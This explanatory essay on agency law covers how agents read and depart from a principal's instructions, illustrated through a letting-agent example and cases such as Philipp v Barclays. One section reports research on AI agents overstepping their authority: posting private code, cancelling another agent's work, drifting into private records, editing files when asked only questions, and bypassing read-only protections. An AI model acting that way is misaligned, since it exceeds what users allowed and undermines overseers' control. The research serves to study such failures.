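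The parties settled in December 2001, after 28 days in court, so the court never ruled on whether Mercury had been careless. Merrill paid an estimated £70 million without admitting fault. PLANSPONSOR's *Landmark Pension Suit Looms* had reported that Unilever wanted close to £75 million and that Merrill had offered £20 million. The settlement was much nearer to Unilever's figure, which suggests Merrill saw a serious risk of losing, but Merrill may also have been paying to avoid a precedent.

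The trustees hadn't watched closely either. They knew that Mercury concentrated on a limited number of UK companies but said in evidence that they hadn't known how risky this was. The pension fund's chief investment officer admitted that she had only "cast her eye over" an important performance report. A 3% tolerance is of little use unless the parties have agreed what happens when the manager exceeds it.

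### The Swedish fund and the Sigma notes

Första AP-fonden, a Swedish state pension fund, went to trial over similar questions and got a judgment. In 2004 it hired the bank that became Bank of New York Mellon to lend out its securities. Borrowers handed over cash as collateral, which the bank invested at its discretion within agreed guidelines.

In *Första Ap-Fonden v Bank of New York Mellon SA/NV and Others* (Blair, 2013), the bank bought notes on five occasions from Sigma, a company that invested in debt, and Sigma repaid them all in full. The bank bought another $35.5 million of notes in March and April 2007. Sigma collapsed in the autumn of 2008, and the fund recovered only about $1.8 million. No other investment in the collateral portfolio defaulted, and total losses came to less than 2% of the portfolio's value, so a 10% trigger would have missed this loss too.

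The parties in effect disagreed about whether the fund's general caution limited the bank's choices beyond the written guidelines. The fund argued that, as a conservative client, it should never have had money in assets that were hard to sell. The bank replied that the notes were easy to sell when it bought them, that they complied with the guidelines, and that no other criteria applied.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Banking and finance disputes review* (2014) reports that Blair found the bank had not breached its contract by buying the notes or continuing to hold them. But by May 2008 the bank was worried about Sigma, and it telephoned the fund without giving a fair view of its concerns, while telling other clients something very different. Blair held that the call was a negligent misrepresentation and a breach of the bank's contractual duty to use reasonable care. He also found that the fund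 would have got out of the notes if the bank had informed it properly, so he held the bank liable for the entire loss in value.

Du Chenne's *Court Favors Swedish AP-fund Over BNY Mellon in Securities Lending Lawsuit* reports that the fund's managing director welcomed the finding that the bank was at fault, while the bank stressed that it acted properly in buying the notes and planning to hold them to maturity. These statements are compatible because a court judges whether a manager kept within the limits separately from whether it took enough care within them. The bank could show that it was entitled to own the notes and still lose the case over two telephone calls. Similarly, Mercury could not have defended itself just by showing that each of its shares was a permitted investment.

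But the duty of care depends on the agent's job. Norton Rose Fulbright contrasts the Swedish case with *Torre v RBS*, in which it acted for the bank. RBS was the agent for lenders to a property company and didn't tell one of them about talks that counted as a default under the loan agreement. The judge held that the contract fully defined RBS's duties and that passing on this information wasn't one of them. RBS's role was largely administrative, whereas Bank of New York Mellon was choosing investments and had promised reasonable care.

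A client who wants early warnings should therefore ask for them in the mandate. Maya could add to the reporting line: "Tell me promptly if you become seriously worried about any holding, even if it is within the limits."

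## Reading an unclear instruction

Maya's investment manager can calculate whether shares make up more than 65% of her portfolio, but her letting agent has to interpret her wording. Before leaving, she texted the agent about applicants for the flat: "No smokers or students with pets." A man who smokes but has no pet now wants to rent it. Maya has ruled him out if "with pets" describes only the students, but not if it describes the smokers too.

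### What the agent reasonably understands

Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reproduces, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when acting. The agent may do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. The principal's private intention doesn't count unless the agent knows it or ought to infer it, so the principal can't make a reasonable act unauthorised by explaining afterwards what she meant.

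If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning applies, however odd it seems to others. Suppose Maya has complained to her agent at length about a tenant who smoked indoors. The agent then knows that she wants no smokers, and the grammar of her text doesn't matter. Without such knowledge, the agent must read the text as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the context, such as a ban on smoking in the lease, and the agent's duty to act for Maya's benefit. An agent who chose the generous reading to earn a quick commission would fail this test.

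Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) explains that the agent must reasonably believe that the principal wants the act, and must also base that belief on something she said or did. It isn't enough that the agent has a good idea about the flat.

### Incidental acts and useful extras

In Open Casebook's example of implied authority, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense but not a games console. An auctioneer may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

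These steps can commit the principal to more than she expects. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over roof shingles. Roofers had ordered the shingles and opened the packages, which had the manufacturer's terms printed on them. The court held that the roofers' acts bound the homeowners to those terms, including a requirement to arbitrate disputes, although the homeowners may never have seen the packages.

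An act can be useful, or closely related to the task, and still need separate authority. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a photographer's business manager may endorse and deposit cheques but understands that she may not make other agreements for him. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back stating that endorsing it releases all claims. Although she may deposit cheques, on her own understanding she has no authority to give up the photographer's claims. Maya's agent would face the same problem if the upstairs neighbour sent a £4,000 cheque with that line on it.

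Similarly, an agent who has to find a tenant may advertise the flat and show people round, since it is hard to find one otherwise. Repainting the living room might attract a better tenant, but the agent can usually find one without doing that. Riedl and Desai mention an AI shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees, when Geoffrey Fowler, the journalist testing it, had only asked it to find cheap eggs. Finding a product is often a step towards buying it, but the agent didn't need to buy the eggs to find them.

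### When two readings are reasonable

Sometimes the context doesn't settle the meaning. In the 1860s Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar at a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within his price, so they shipped that. Livingston refused it because he had wanted a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The agents had read his letter as permission to buy what was available.

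In *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), the House of Lords decided for the agents, holding that if an order can fairly be read in two ways and the agent acts on one reading in good faith, the principal can't reject the act because he meant the other. *Secretarial practice*, a manual for company secretaries, applies this rule to powers of attorney and adds that the attorney should follow the chosen reading consistently.

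An American court had justified such a rule in *Courcier v. Ritter* (1825) by saying that the writer should bear the loss for being imprecise. The rule gives principals a reason to write clearly, but it protects the agent only when the principal wrote the unclear words. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York case, the plaintiff claimed $2,655 because a shipping contract didn't set the freight rates he wanted for Bombay and Calcutta. The court remarked that the defendants would have been safe if the disputed phrase had appeared in the plaintiff's own letters of instruction. An AI agent that drafts a payment mandate from a user's request, or works from its own summary of a long conversation, may have written the unclear words itself.

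A short message can give an agent a lot of authority. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, decided in Ceylon in 1921, the London merchant Samuel Weiss telegraphed his representative, Gordon Bonas, to get a seller to renew an expired offer. Bonas thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and did. The court held Weiss to the contract and decided that the seller could also rely on Bonas's reading. Bonas also received a telegram that read "arrange fibre first". The Chief Justice thought this let Bonas make any reasonable arrangement to ship the fibre, including promising to pay extra freight, which the seller put at £378.

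The principal's silence can also support the agent's reading. *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), an Australian case, concerned agents whose written authority mentioned the principals' approval. The High Court thought the document could reasonably mean that the agents were allowed to make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the principals objected. If the principals did not object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that they had agreed.

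*European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit, limits the protection these rules give an agent who chooses a convenient reading instead of asking. Robert Goff explained in the Court of Appeal that someone who relies on his own reading must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, an agent may well have to ask the principal before acting, especially with modern communications. Livingston's agents would have waited months for a reply by letter, but Maya's agent can text her, so the same unclear words may protect an agent less now than they did in 1872.

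These cases and the *Restatement* suggest a procedure for the agent:

1. Use the principal's own meaning if you know it.
2. Otherwise, rule out any reading that a reasonable and loyal person in your position wouldn't adopt.
3. If one reading remains, act on it and take the ordinary steps it requires.
4. If you can see that two remain, ask the principal if there is time.
5. If you can't ask, choose the one you honestly think she meant, tell her which you chose and keep to it.

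An agent who had never heard Maya's views on smoking would get to the fourth step and should text her before replying to the applicant.

### Text or purpose

Lawyers disagree about how much evidence a reader should use beyond the words. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), favour relying on the text for contracts between firms. A court that also hears about negotiations and trade customs may make fewer mistakes, but the trial costs more. Mistakes that fall evenly on both sides largely cancel out for a firm with many contracts, which cares mainly about its average result. A narrow reading also makes it harder for a firm that regrets a deal to argue that the words meant something else. Firms that want a court to consider the context can say so in the contract.

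Some evidence suggests that firms prefer courts that stay close to a contract's text. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller reported in 2009 that about 46% of 2,882 contracts of American public companies specified the law of New York, where courts do this. Fewer than 8% specified the law of California, where courts are more open to context. But New York also has a large financial industry and experienced commercial judges, so firms may have chosen its law for other reasons.

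Contextualists think a reader can't find the meaning without knowing the circumstances. Arthur Corbin, a leading American contract scholar, argued that a judge who ignores the context ends up relying on their own experience instead. Juliet Kostritsky has pointed out that literal reading also lets opportunists take advantage of wording the other side never intended.

A tenant with a British lease could end it on its third anniversary, 13 January 1995, but gave notice for 12 January. The landlord argued that this made the notice invalid, which would have left the tenant paying rent for years. In *Mannai Investment v. Eagle Star* (1997), the House of Lords upheld the notice by three votes to two because any reasonable landlord would have understood what the tenant meant. Lord Goff was one of the dissenters.

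The argument for sticking to the text is weaker between Maya and her agent. She has one flat, so her losses won't average out over many contracts, and she writes instructions on her phone without a lawyer. If reading her old emails takes £20 worth of the agent's time and raises the chance of understanding her correctly from 80% to 90%, it is worth doing when a mistake would cost more than £200. An AI agent can read the emails for pennies, so it usually should. A bank clerk who receives Maya's power of attorney can check the document but not her past conversations. It therefore makes sense for outsiders like the clerk to keep close to the text, while the agent considers what Maya was trying to achieve.

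An agent that reads instructions for their purpose is easier to manipulate. The smoker might tell the agent, "Maya told me she only minds dogs." A strictly literal agent would ignore him, but one looking for Maya's purpose might count this as evidence of what she meant. The *Restatement* reduces this risk because it requires the agent to base its belief on what Maya said or did, and a stranger's unconfirmed report is poor evidence of that.

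### Developers' rules on interpretation

AI developers have mostly favored an instruction's purpose over its literal wording. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, directs a model to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. The model should infer goals that users and developers haven't stated, but it shouldn't pursue goals of its own. For longer independent tasks, it should keep to an agreed scope that covers which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it should check with the user. By default, it should treat text in a web page or file as information, not as an instruction.

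Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The law makes a similar distinction between incidental acts and useful extras.

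The constitution also includes an example with two reasonable readings. A business instructs Claude to reply only in formal English, and then a customer writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and not thought of French speakers, or it may have wanted only English. If nothing in the context settles this, Claude might reply formally in both languages. The reply would be longer and would break the instruction's literal wording, but it would satisfy either purpose. Few ambiguities can be handled this easily. For example, the agent can't both accept and reject the smoker.

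According to *THE Journal*, Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That requirement suggests that a model shouldn't choose a reading of an unclear rule just because it would let the work continue, though it doesn't settle what the rule means. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training.

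### A stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of reading for purpose. An AI designer writes a reward, which is a score for the machine to maximise, with certain circumstances in mind. The machine should treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the whole of it. By Bayes' rule,

P(true goal | stated goal, circumstances) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, circumstances) × P(true goal).

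The machine first assigns a probability to each goal the designer might have, then estimates how likely she would be to state the goal she did if that were her real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that would have produced good behaviour in the circumstances they had in mind.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. The robot then has to cross a new landscape that contains some. A robot that follows the reward literally may walk straight through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that the designer could have written the same reward whether she thought lava harmless or disastrous. It is therefore uncertain about lava, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around.

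Maya wrote "keep it let" when she expected every applicant to want a year's tenancy. She might be happy with any occupant, or she might want only residents. She would have written the same words either way, so the agent can't tell from them which she wants. If the agent first thought the two equally likely, it should still think so when tourists offer £600 for an empty fortnight. Suppose the let is worth £600 to Maya if any occupant will do, but costs her £5,000 in trouble with the building if she wants only residents. The expected result is 0.5 × £600 − 0.5 × £5,000, a loss of £2,200, so the agent should refuse or ask.

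Now suppose Maya had seen holiday lets on the list of applicants and written "take anyone". There might be a 90% chance she would write that if any occupant would do, and a 10% chance if she wanted only residents. The agent should then be 90% sure that any occupant will do, and accepting the tourists has an expected gain of £40. Her words are better evidence here because she knew about the holiday lets when she wrote them.

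The method needs a reasonable initial estimate of what the principal might want and a record of what she had in mind when she wrote the instruction. It can also make an agent too cautious. An agent that avoids anything Maya didn't picture might refuse a good boiler from an unfamiliar brand.

### How AI agents read their authority

AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 test tasks that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures whether agents stay within their instructions. Each task lists what counts as success and which acts lie outside the assignment. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by posting the user's sensitive code there from the user's account, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix. The software doesn't block such acts, but the agent can complete every task without them.

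The overreach rate averaged 19.2%, and extra reasoning effort barely changed it. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 across combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden act did direct harm and in 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluation limited to harmful acts would have missed more than a third of the overreach.

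Ordinary pressures led to more overreach than malicious texts did. Perhaps this is because an everyday shortcut looks like an incidental step, while a malicious text may contain a command that is easier to recognise as coming from someone else.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The odds of overreach were still about 40% lower after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This association may not be causal, because agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to see, which would also make them less likely to cross it. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would reduce overreach only from 19.2% to about 14%. The simulated user also answered every question, which few principals do.

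Three studies from November 2026 look at particular mistakes. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes what the software lets an agent do from what someone has assigned it to do. The staff of a letting office, for example, may have keys to every flat, but each looks after only some. According to Kanchi, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests because they wrongly believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

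Kanchi gave each of two AI agents a software release to prepare. Each agent's login allowed it to cancel the other's work, and a written record stated which release belonged to which agent. No agent interfered with the other's release when the list of suggested actions left it out, although the tools for doing so were still available. Agents did interfere when the list included the other's release, the reward depended on beating the other agent, and the prompt stated what interfering would achieve. Under those conditions, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 sessions, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. When the prompt didn't state what interfering would achieve, the figures were 6, 3 and 20. The agents may have taken the list as a hint about what they were allowed to do, or it may just have drawn their attention to the option.

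Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 sessions. Most of their stated reasons were about harm to the other agent, not about whose work it was, so it isn't clear whether they would also leave its work alone when changing it would do no harm. Kanchi also tested software that blocked every attempt to interfere. The software didn't detect when an agent stayed within its assignment but exaggerated the urgency of its own job to push the other agent's job down a queue.

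An agent may also exceed its authority gradually, through steps that each seem to follow from the one before. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but it looks through private customer records and then searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks with a tempting shortcut of this kind. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took unauthorised steps in 43% to 61% of runs. These steps were usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without them in 86% of the tasks they analysed.

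Agents tended to collect too much data between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and to extend the task or continue after it should have ended between 60% and 80%. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest limiting information gathering at the start and checking later whether the job is already done. They also tested a harness that separates planning from action. It cut one Qwen model's rate of unauthorised steps from 61% to 8%, but the model's success in the runs without such steps fell from 94% to 23%.

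These rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks on which trial agents had taken an unauthorised step in at least two of eight attempts. A human reviewer also found a workable permitted route in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks. Cao and colleagues found that more capable models drifted more, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no link between finishing tasks and overreach. The difference may come from the choice of models. Three of Zhang and colleagues' four models completed about 95% of their tasks, while Cao and colleagues included some that rarely got far enough to drift. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, drifted in only 3% of runs but completed only 27%.

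Coding agents also sometimes treat a question as an instruction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* took 100 real programming sessions and had another AI continue them in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied that the change was fully feasible and that it had already made it. Some of the edits affected only comments or notes, but the user hadn't asked for those either.

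In another test, the agents had to add a feature but found that the file they needed was read-only. They got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. They could have mistaken the error for a fault rather than a restriction, so the researchers repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek then never got around the protection. Kimi still did so in 13 sessions, and in one of them it called the rule "a hard constraint" before looking for a way around it.

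## Departing from a clear instruction

Even a clear instruction, such as "up to £500 on any one job", can work against the person who gave it. Circumstances may change after it is given, as when a pipe bursts and the repair costs £900. Or someone may have used deception to obtain it, as when Maya's cousin tricked her into instructing the agent to let the flat at half rent. Disobeying might help Maya in both cases, but the law is much more likely to allow it when circumstances have changed.

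### When circumstances change

An agent normally has to follow the principal's instructions. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires agents to comply with all lawful ones. German, Swiss and American law each make a narrow exception for events the principal doesn't know about.

Section 665 of the German Civil Code lets an agent depart from an instruction when the agent may assume that the principal would approve if she knew the facts. The agent must tell her first and wait for her decision, unless waiting is dangerous. Section 665 covers unpaid agents, and section 675 extends it to paid ones.

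Article 397 of the Swiss *Code of Obligations* (1911) is stricter and makes an agent who departs without good reason bear any damage to the principal. The American rule is section 47 of the *Restatement of Agency*. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island quoted it from the first edition in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria* (1934), and the second edition (1958) kept it.

| | Germany, section 665 | Switzerland, article 397 | United States, section 47 |
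|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the principal | Tell her and wait, unless delay is dangerous | Circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission | Contacting her is impracticable |
| Reason for departing | The agent may assume she would approve | The agent may "safely assume" she would approve | The agent reasonably believes it necessary to prevent substantial loss |
| Events covered | Any facts she doesn't know | Any facts she doesn't know | Unforeseen ones for which the authority makes no provision |

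The American rule covers only losses. Suppose Maya told her agent to renew the flat's insurance with her usual company. On the last day of cover, while she is on a plane, the agent finds the same cover elsewhere for £150 less. Under Swiss law, the agent could switch if it was safe to assume that she didn't care which company she used. Under American law, it probably couldn't rely on section 47, because paying an extra £150 isn't a substantial loss.

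The three rules still set a similar test. An agent may depart from a clear instruction when the agent can't reach the principal in time and she would approve if she knew the facts. The agent must also tell her promptly. Only the German section mentions this duty, but agents elsewhere have a general duty to keep the principal informed.

In 1888 the Supreme Court of Missouri applied the emergency rule to a case in which a man had sent a messenger to fetch a particular doctor for his sick wife. The doctor wasn't available, and the messenger would have had to ride fourteen miles back for new instructions, so he hired another doctor. The court held that he had the authority to do so. The husband had also let the second doctor treat his wife without objecting, which would probably have bound him to pay anyway.

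In the Rhode Island case, the president of a mutual-aid society sued four of its other officers in the society's name. A court order then stopped the four from holding a meeting, so they hired a lawyer for the society without meeting first. The judges held that the officers had authority to do this because the society couldn't make any formal decision for itself, and it had to pay the lawyer $225. The officers also needed a lawyer for their own defence, so it is less clear than in the doctor's case that they acted for the society.

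The agent must still be able to do something about the emergency. The Arkansas Supreme Court (1923) accepted that whoever is in charge at a remote site may act for an absent employer when a worker is injured. But it refused to make an employer pay an undertaker a foreman had hired for a worker who was already dead.

Changed circumstances can also end an agent's authority. Under section 3.09 of the current *Restatement*, this happens when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If Maya has told her agent to have the living room painted in March and a flood soaks the walls in February, the agent should cancel the painters.

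### Agency of necessity

English law calls this emergency power agency of necessity, and much of it comes from trade and transport. Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, an extract from an old treatise, gives the example of an agent ordered to sell goods at a fixed price. If the goods are perishable, the agent may sell them for less to prevent a greater loss. A ship's master likewise gains extra powers over the ship and its cargo in an emergency.

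Agents have often failed to prove necessity. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a shipment of tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. The railway sold the tomatoes locally because they were going off. It lost the case because it could have contacted the owner first.

In *Prager v. Blatspiel* (1924), London fur dealers held skins for a merchant in Romania, whom they couldn't contact after the German occupation in the First World War. They sold the skins and argued that they had no choice. The judge found that the skins would have kept in storage and that the dealers hadn't acted in good faith. Fur prices were rising, so the dealers had a selfish reason to claim there was an emergency.

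German law is more lenient with someone who has no instructions and steps in to avert danger, such as a neighbour who breaks down Maya's door to turn off the water. Under the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation*, the neighbour must tell her as soon as feasible, but is liable only for deliberate or grossly negligent harm. A stricter rule might deter people from helping.

### Asking a court instead

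A trustee often can't ask the person who wrote the instructions, because that person is dead, but a court can approve a departure from them. When the newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911, he left his shares in the company that published the New York *World* in a trust. His will forbade the trustees to sell them under any circumstances. By 1931 the losses at the company's papers threatened the value of the whole investment, and the trustees asked a court for permission to sell.

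In *In re Pulitzer* (1931), New York judge James Foley allowed the sale. He concluded that Pulitzer's main purpose was to provide for his family and that he couldn't have meant the trust to fail along with the papers. Foley also noted that the ban covered the company's shares but didn't mention its newspapers. The Scripps-Howard chain bought the newspapers for about $5 million and merged the *World* into one of its own titles.

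Pulitzer might have objected, because in his will he also urged his descendants to preserve the *World* as a public institution, from motives "higher than mere gain". Foley had to decide which purpose mattered more. Pulitzer's sons were trustees and stood to benefit from his answer, which is a good reason to leave such a decision to a judge.

American trust law has since made this a general power. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law, lets a court change a trust's terms because of circumstances its creator didn't anticipate, following the creator's probable intention as far as practicable. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* goes further and requires a trustee to apply to the court on learning that a term about how to run the trust could cause substantial harm, so a trustee who simply obeys such a term can be at fault.

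### The burst pipe

Maya is on an eleven-hour flight when a pipe bursts in her flat. A plumber can repair it now for £900. If the agent waits until she lands, the water will do £6,000 of damage. Her written limit is £500 a job. Her line about cases the instructions don't cover doesn't apply, because the limit covers every repair.

The agent rings and texts but can't reach her in time. She set the limit to save money, and breaking it would save her £5,100, so she would almost certainly approve. The agent should authorise the repair and immediately send her the quote and photographs. Under section 670 of the German code, she would then have to repay any expense that the agent could consider necessary in the circumstances.

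An American lawyer might object that section 47 doesn't apply, since the £500 limit provides for repairs. The agent's best answer is that Maya set the limit for ordinary repairs and never thought about a flood.

The agent should also look for a way to obey. If closing a valve stops the water, waiting does little harm and the £500 limit still applies. If a plumber can make the pipe safe for £150, the agent should pay for that and leave the full repair until Maya lands. The emergency doesn't justify paying for a new bathroom. If Maya answers the phone and refuses, the agent has no emergency authority to overrule her.

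The agent might have misjudged what she wants. Perhaps the owner of the building is responsible for the pipe and would have paid for both the repair and the damage, in which case the agent has wasted £900. If *p* is the chance that she would want the repair, going ahead is better on average when

£5,100 × *p* > £900 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* only has to be above 15%. "Safely assume" clearly asks for more than that. The higher standard does no harm here because the agent can easily meet it.

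An AI agent with a £500 limit on its payment card can't pay for the repair, however sure it is. If there is a 1% chance of such an emergency during Maya's six months away, the limit costs her about £51 on average. That may be a fair price for protection against an agent that overspends. She could reduce this cost by adding a line to her instructions: "If fire, gas or water threatens the flat and I don't answer within an hour, you may spend up to £1,500 to stop the damage." A second card that only her sister can unlock would keep a person involved.

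### When someone has deceived the principal

In the cousin's case, the agent can reach Maya, and she has already given her answer. The question is whether the agent may ignore her answer because she gave it for a bad reason. English law has considered this question most fully in cases about banks, which act as their customers' agents when they make payments.

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) concerned two payments that Fiona Philipp told her bank to make. In February 2018 a man who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority persuaded her and her husband Robin that they needed to move their savings to "safe accounts". Robin transferred £950,000 into her Barclays account. On 10 March she went to a branch and ordered a payment of £400,000 to a company in the United Arab Emirates, and on 13 March she ordered another of £300,000. The bank rang her before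 each payment, and she confirmed both.

A police officer had warned the couple on 5 March that someone was defrauding them, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate. On 16 March the police told the bank, which froze the account. Mrs Philipp still tried to send the remaining £250,000 three days later, and the couple invented an urgent contract to get the block lifted. They accepted that they had been defrauded only after a third police visit on 26 March, by which time the £700,000 was gone.

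Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The five judges unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Leggatt explained that a bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's clear and valid payment order promptly, and that it isn't for the bank to judge whether the payment is wise. A bank must also use reasonable care, but only where an order is unclear, of doubtful validity or leaves a choice about how to carry it out, so this duty doesn't justify refusing a clear and valid order.

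Her lawyers also argued that she hadn't intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt replied that an intention based on a lie is still real. The lie gave her a claim against the fraudster, but the bank hadn't deceived her.

If a bank has reasonable grounds to think that someone giving orders on a customer's behalf is stealing, it does have to find out whether the customer authorised the payment. Lord Leggatt discussed the case of Sir Harold Reckitt, who gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, a power of attorney while he was abroad and told his bank that it covered cheques "without restriction". Terrington used a cheque to help buy himself a Rolls-Royce, and the House of Lords held in 1929 that no principal could have meant to authorise that. Mrs Philipp gave her orders in person, so her bank had nothing to verify.

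The strict duty has limits. A bank can't be obliged to break the law, for example by moving money without official consent when it suspects the money is criminal property. Lord Leggatt also quoted an Australian judge, who gave the example of a carrier with orders to leave goods on a particular loading platform. If the carrier arrives to find the factory on fire, no reasonable person would expect the carrier to obey. But the carrier knows something the customer doesn't, whereas Mrs Philipp had already heard the warning from the police and didn't believe it.

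A bank and its customer can agree on a different rule. The court's summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), notes that their contract could bar the bank from carrying out orders it reasonably believes to be the result of a trick. Barclays' terms didn't include such a bar. The court did let Mrs Philipp continue with a claim that the bank was too slow to try to recall the money. She had reported the fraud on 27 March, and the bank first tried on 31 May.

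### Pausing without overriding

Britain has since given banks more time. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*, a payment normally has to arrive by the end of the business day after the customer orders it. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let a bank delay a payment if, by that deadline, it has established reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the order.

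The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or others and decide whether to pay. It has until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. By the end of the first business day, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges and interest she incurs because of the delay, even if its suspicion was reasonable. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* quotes the minister responsible, who wanted banks to have time to "break the fraudster's spell".

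The power covers only payments in sterling within the UK, so it wouldn't have helped the Philipps. Had it covered their payments, the bank could have held the £300,000 order of 13 March until 19 March. That might have saved the money, because the police contacted the bank on 16 March, but the bank would have needed to find grounds for suspicion by 14 March. Using the delay to phone Mrs Philipp again probably wouldn't have changed her mind.

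American brokerage firms can wait longer under Rule 2165 of FINRA, the body that oversees them. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. As amended in 2022, it lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a trade if the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The firm must start a review at once and, within two business days, notify everyone authorised to use the account and any trusted contact the customer has named, except anyone it suspects.

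The first hold can last 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. A trusted contact may persuade a customer who no longer listens to the firm, but eleven weeks is a long time to keep people from their own money. The rule permits firms to impose a hold but doesn't require them to.

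The law sets a lower standard for a pause than for a refusal because a mistaken pause usually does less harm. Lord Leggatt cited a New Zealand case in which a bank refused a payment because it believed paying would assist a breach of trust. The bank had no defence, even if its belief was reasonable, because it couldn't show any actual wrongdoing. British banks, by contrast, need only reasonable grounds to use their power to delay a payment. According to a policy note on the website of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, banks can also refuse a payment order and must normally give reasons. But under the main regulations they can't refuse an order that is lawful and meets the terms of the customer's contract.

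Suppose Maya's flat is empty and the full rent is £1,200 a month. Letting it to the cousin's friend at half price for two years would cost her £14,400. If the agent waits four days to sign and tells Maya why the cousin may be wrong about rents, she loses about £79 of the friend's rent. The delay is worth it if it has more than a 0.6% chance of saving her from the deal. If she confirms the instruction, the agent signs the lease.

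An agent with the power to override instructions could refuse even then. Refusing would save Maya £14,400 if she was still under her cousin's influence. But she may have a reason that she hasn't mentioned, such as wanting to help a friend who has just left a violent husband. The agent has no good way to weigh such a reason against the money, and a refusal would leave Maya no say over her own flat.

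A pause can do as much harm as a refusal when the order is urgent. If the Philipps' contract had been real, holding the payment for one day would have lost them the contract, and the British regulations make the bank pay only charges and interest for a delay. An agent who could renew a pause after every unwelcome answer could in effect override the order, so the pause needs a time limit. Maya could write: "If an order of mine would lose me more than £5,000, tell me why you're worried and wait up to two days. If I confirm it, do it."

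### When disobedience pays

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the same choice mathematically. At each step a person gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want the best result for the person, but only she knows how much she cares about each feature of the result, such as cost or speed. If φ(*a*) lists the features of an action *a* and θ lists the weights she gives them, the action is worth θ·φ(*a*) to her. She tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

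P(she orders *a*) ∝ exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β).

When β is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action. As β grows, her orders become more random. The robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best on that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

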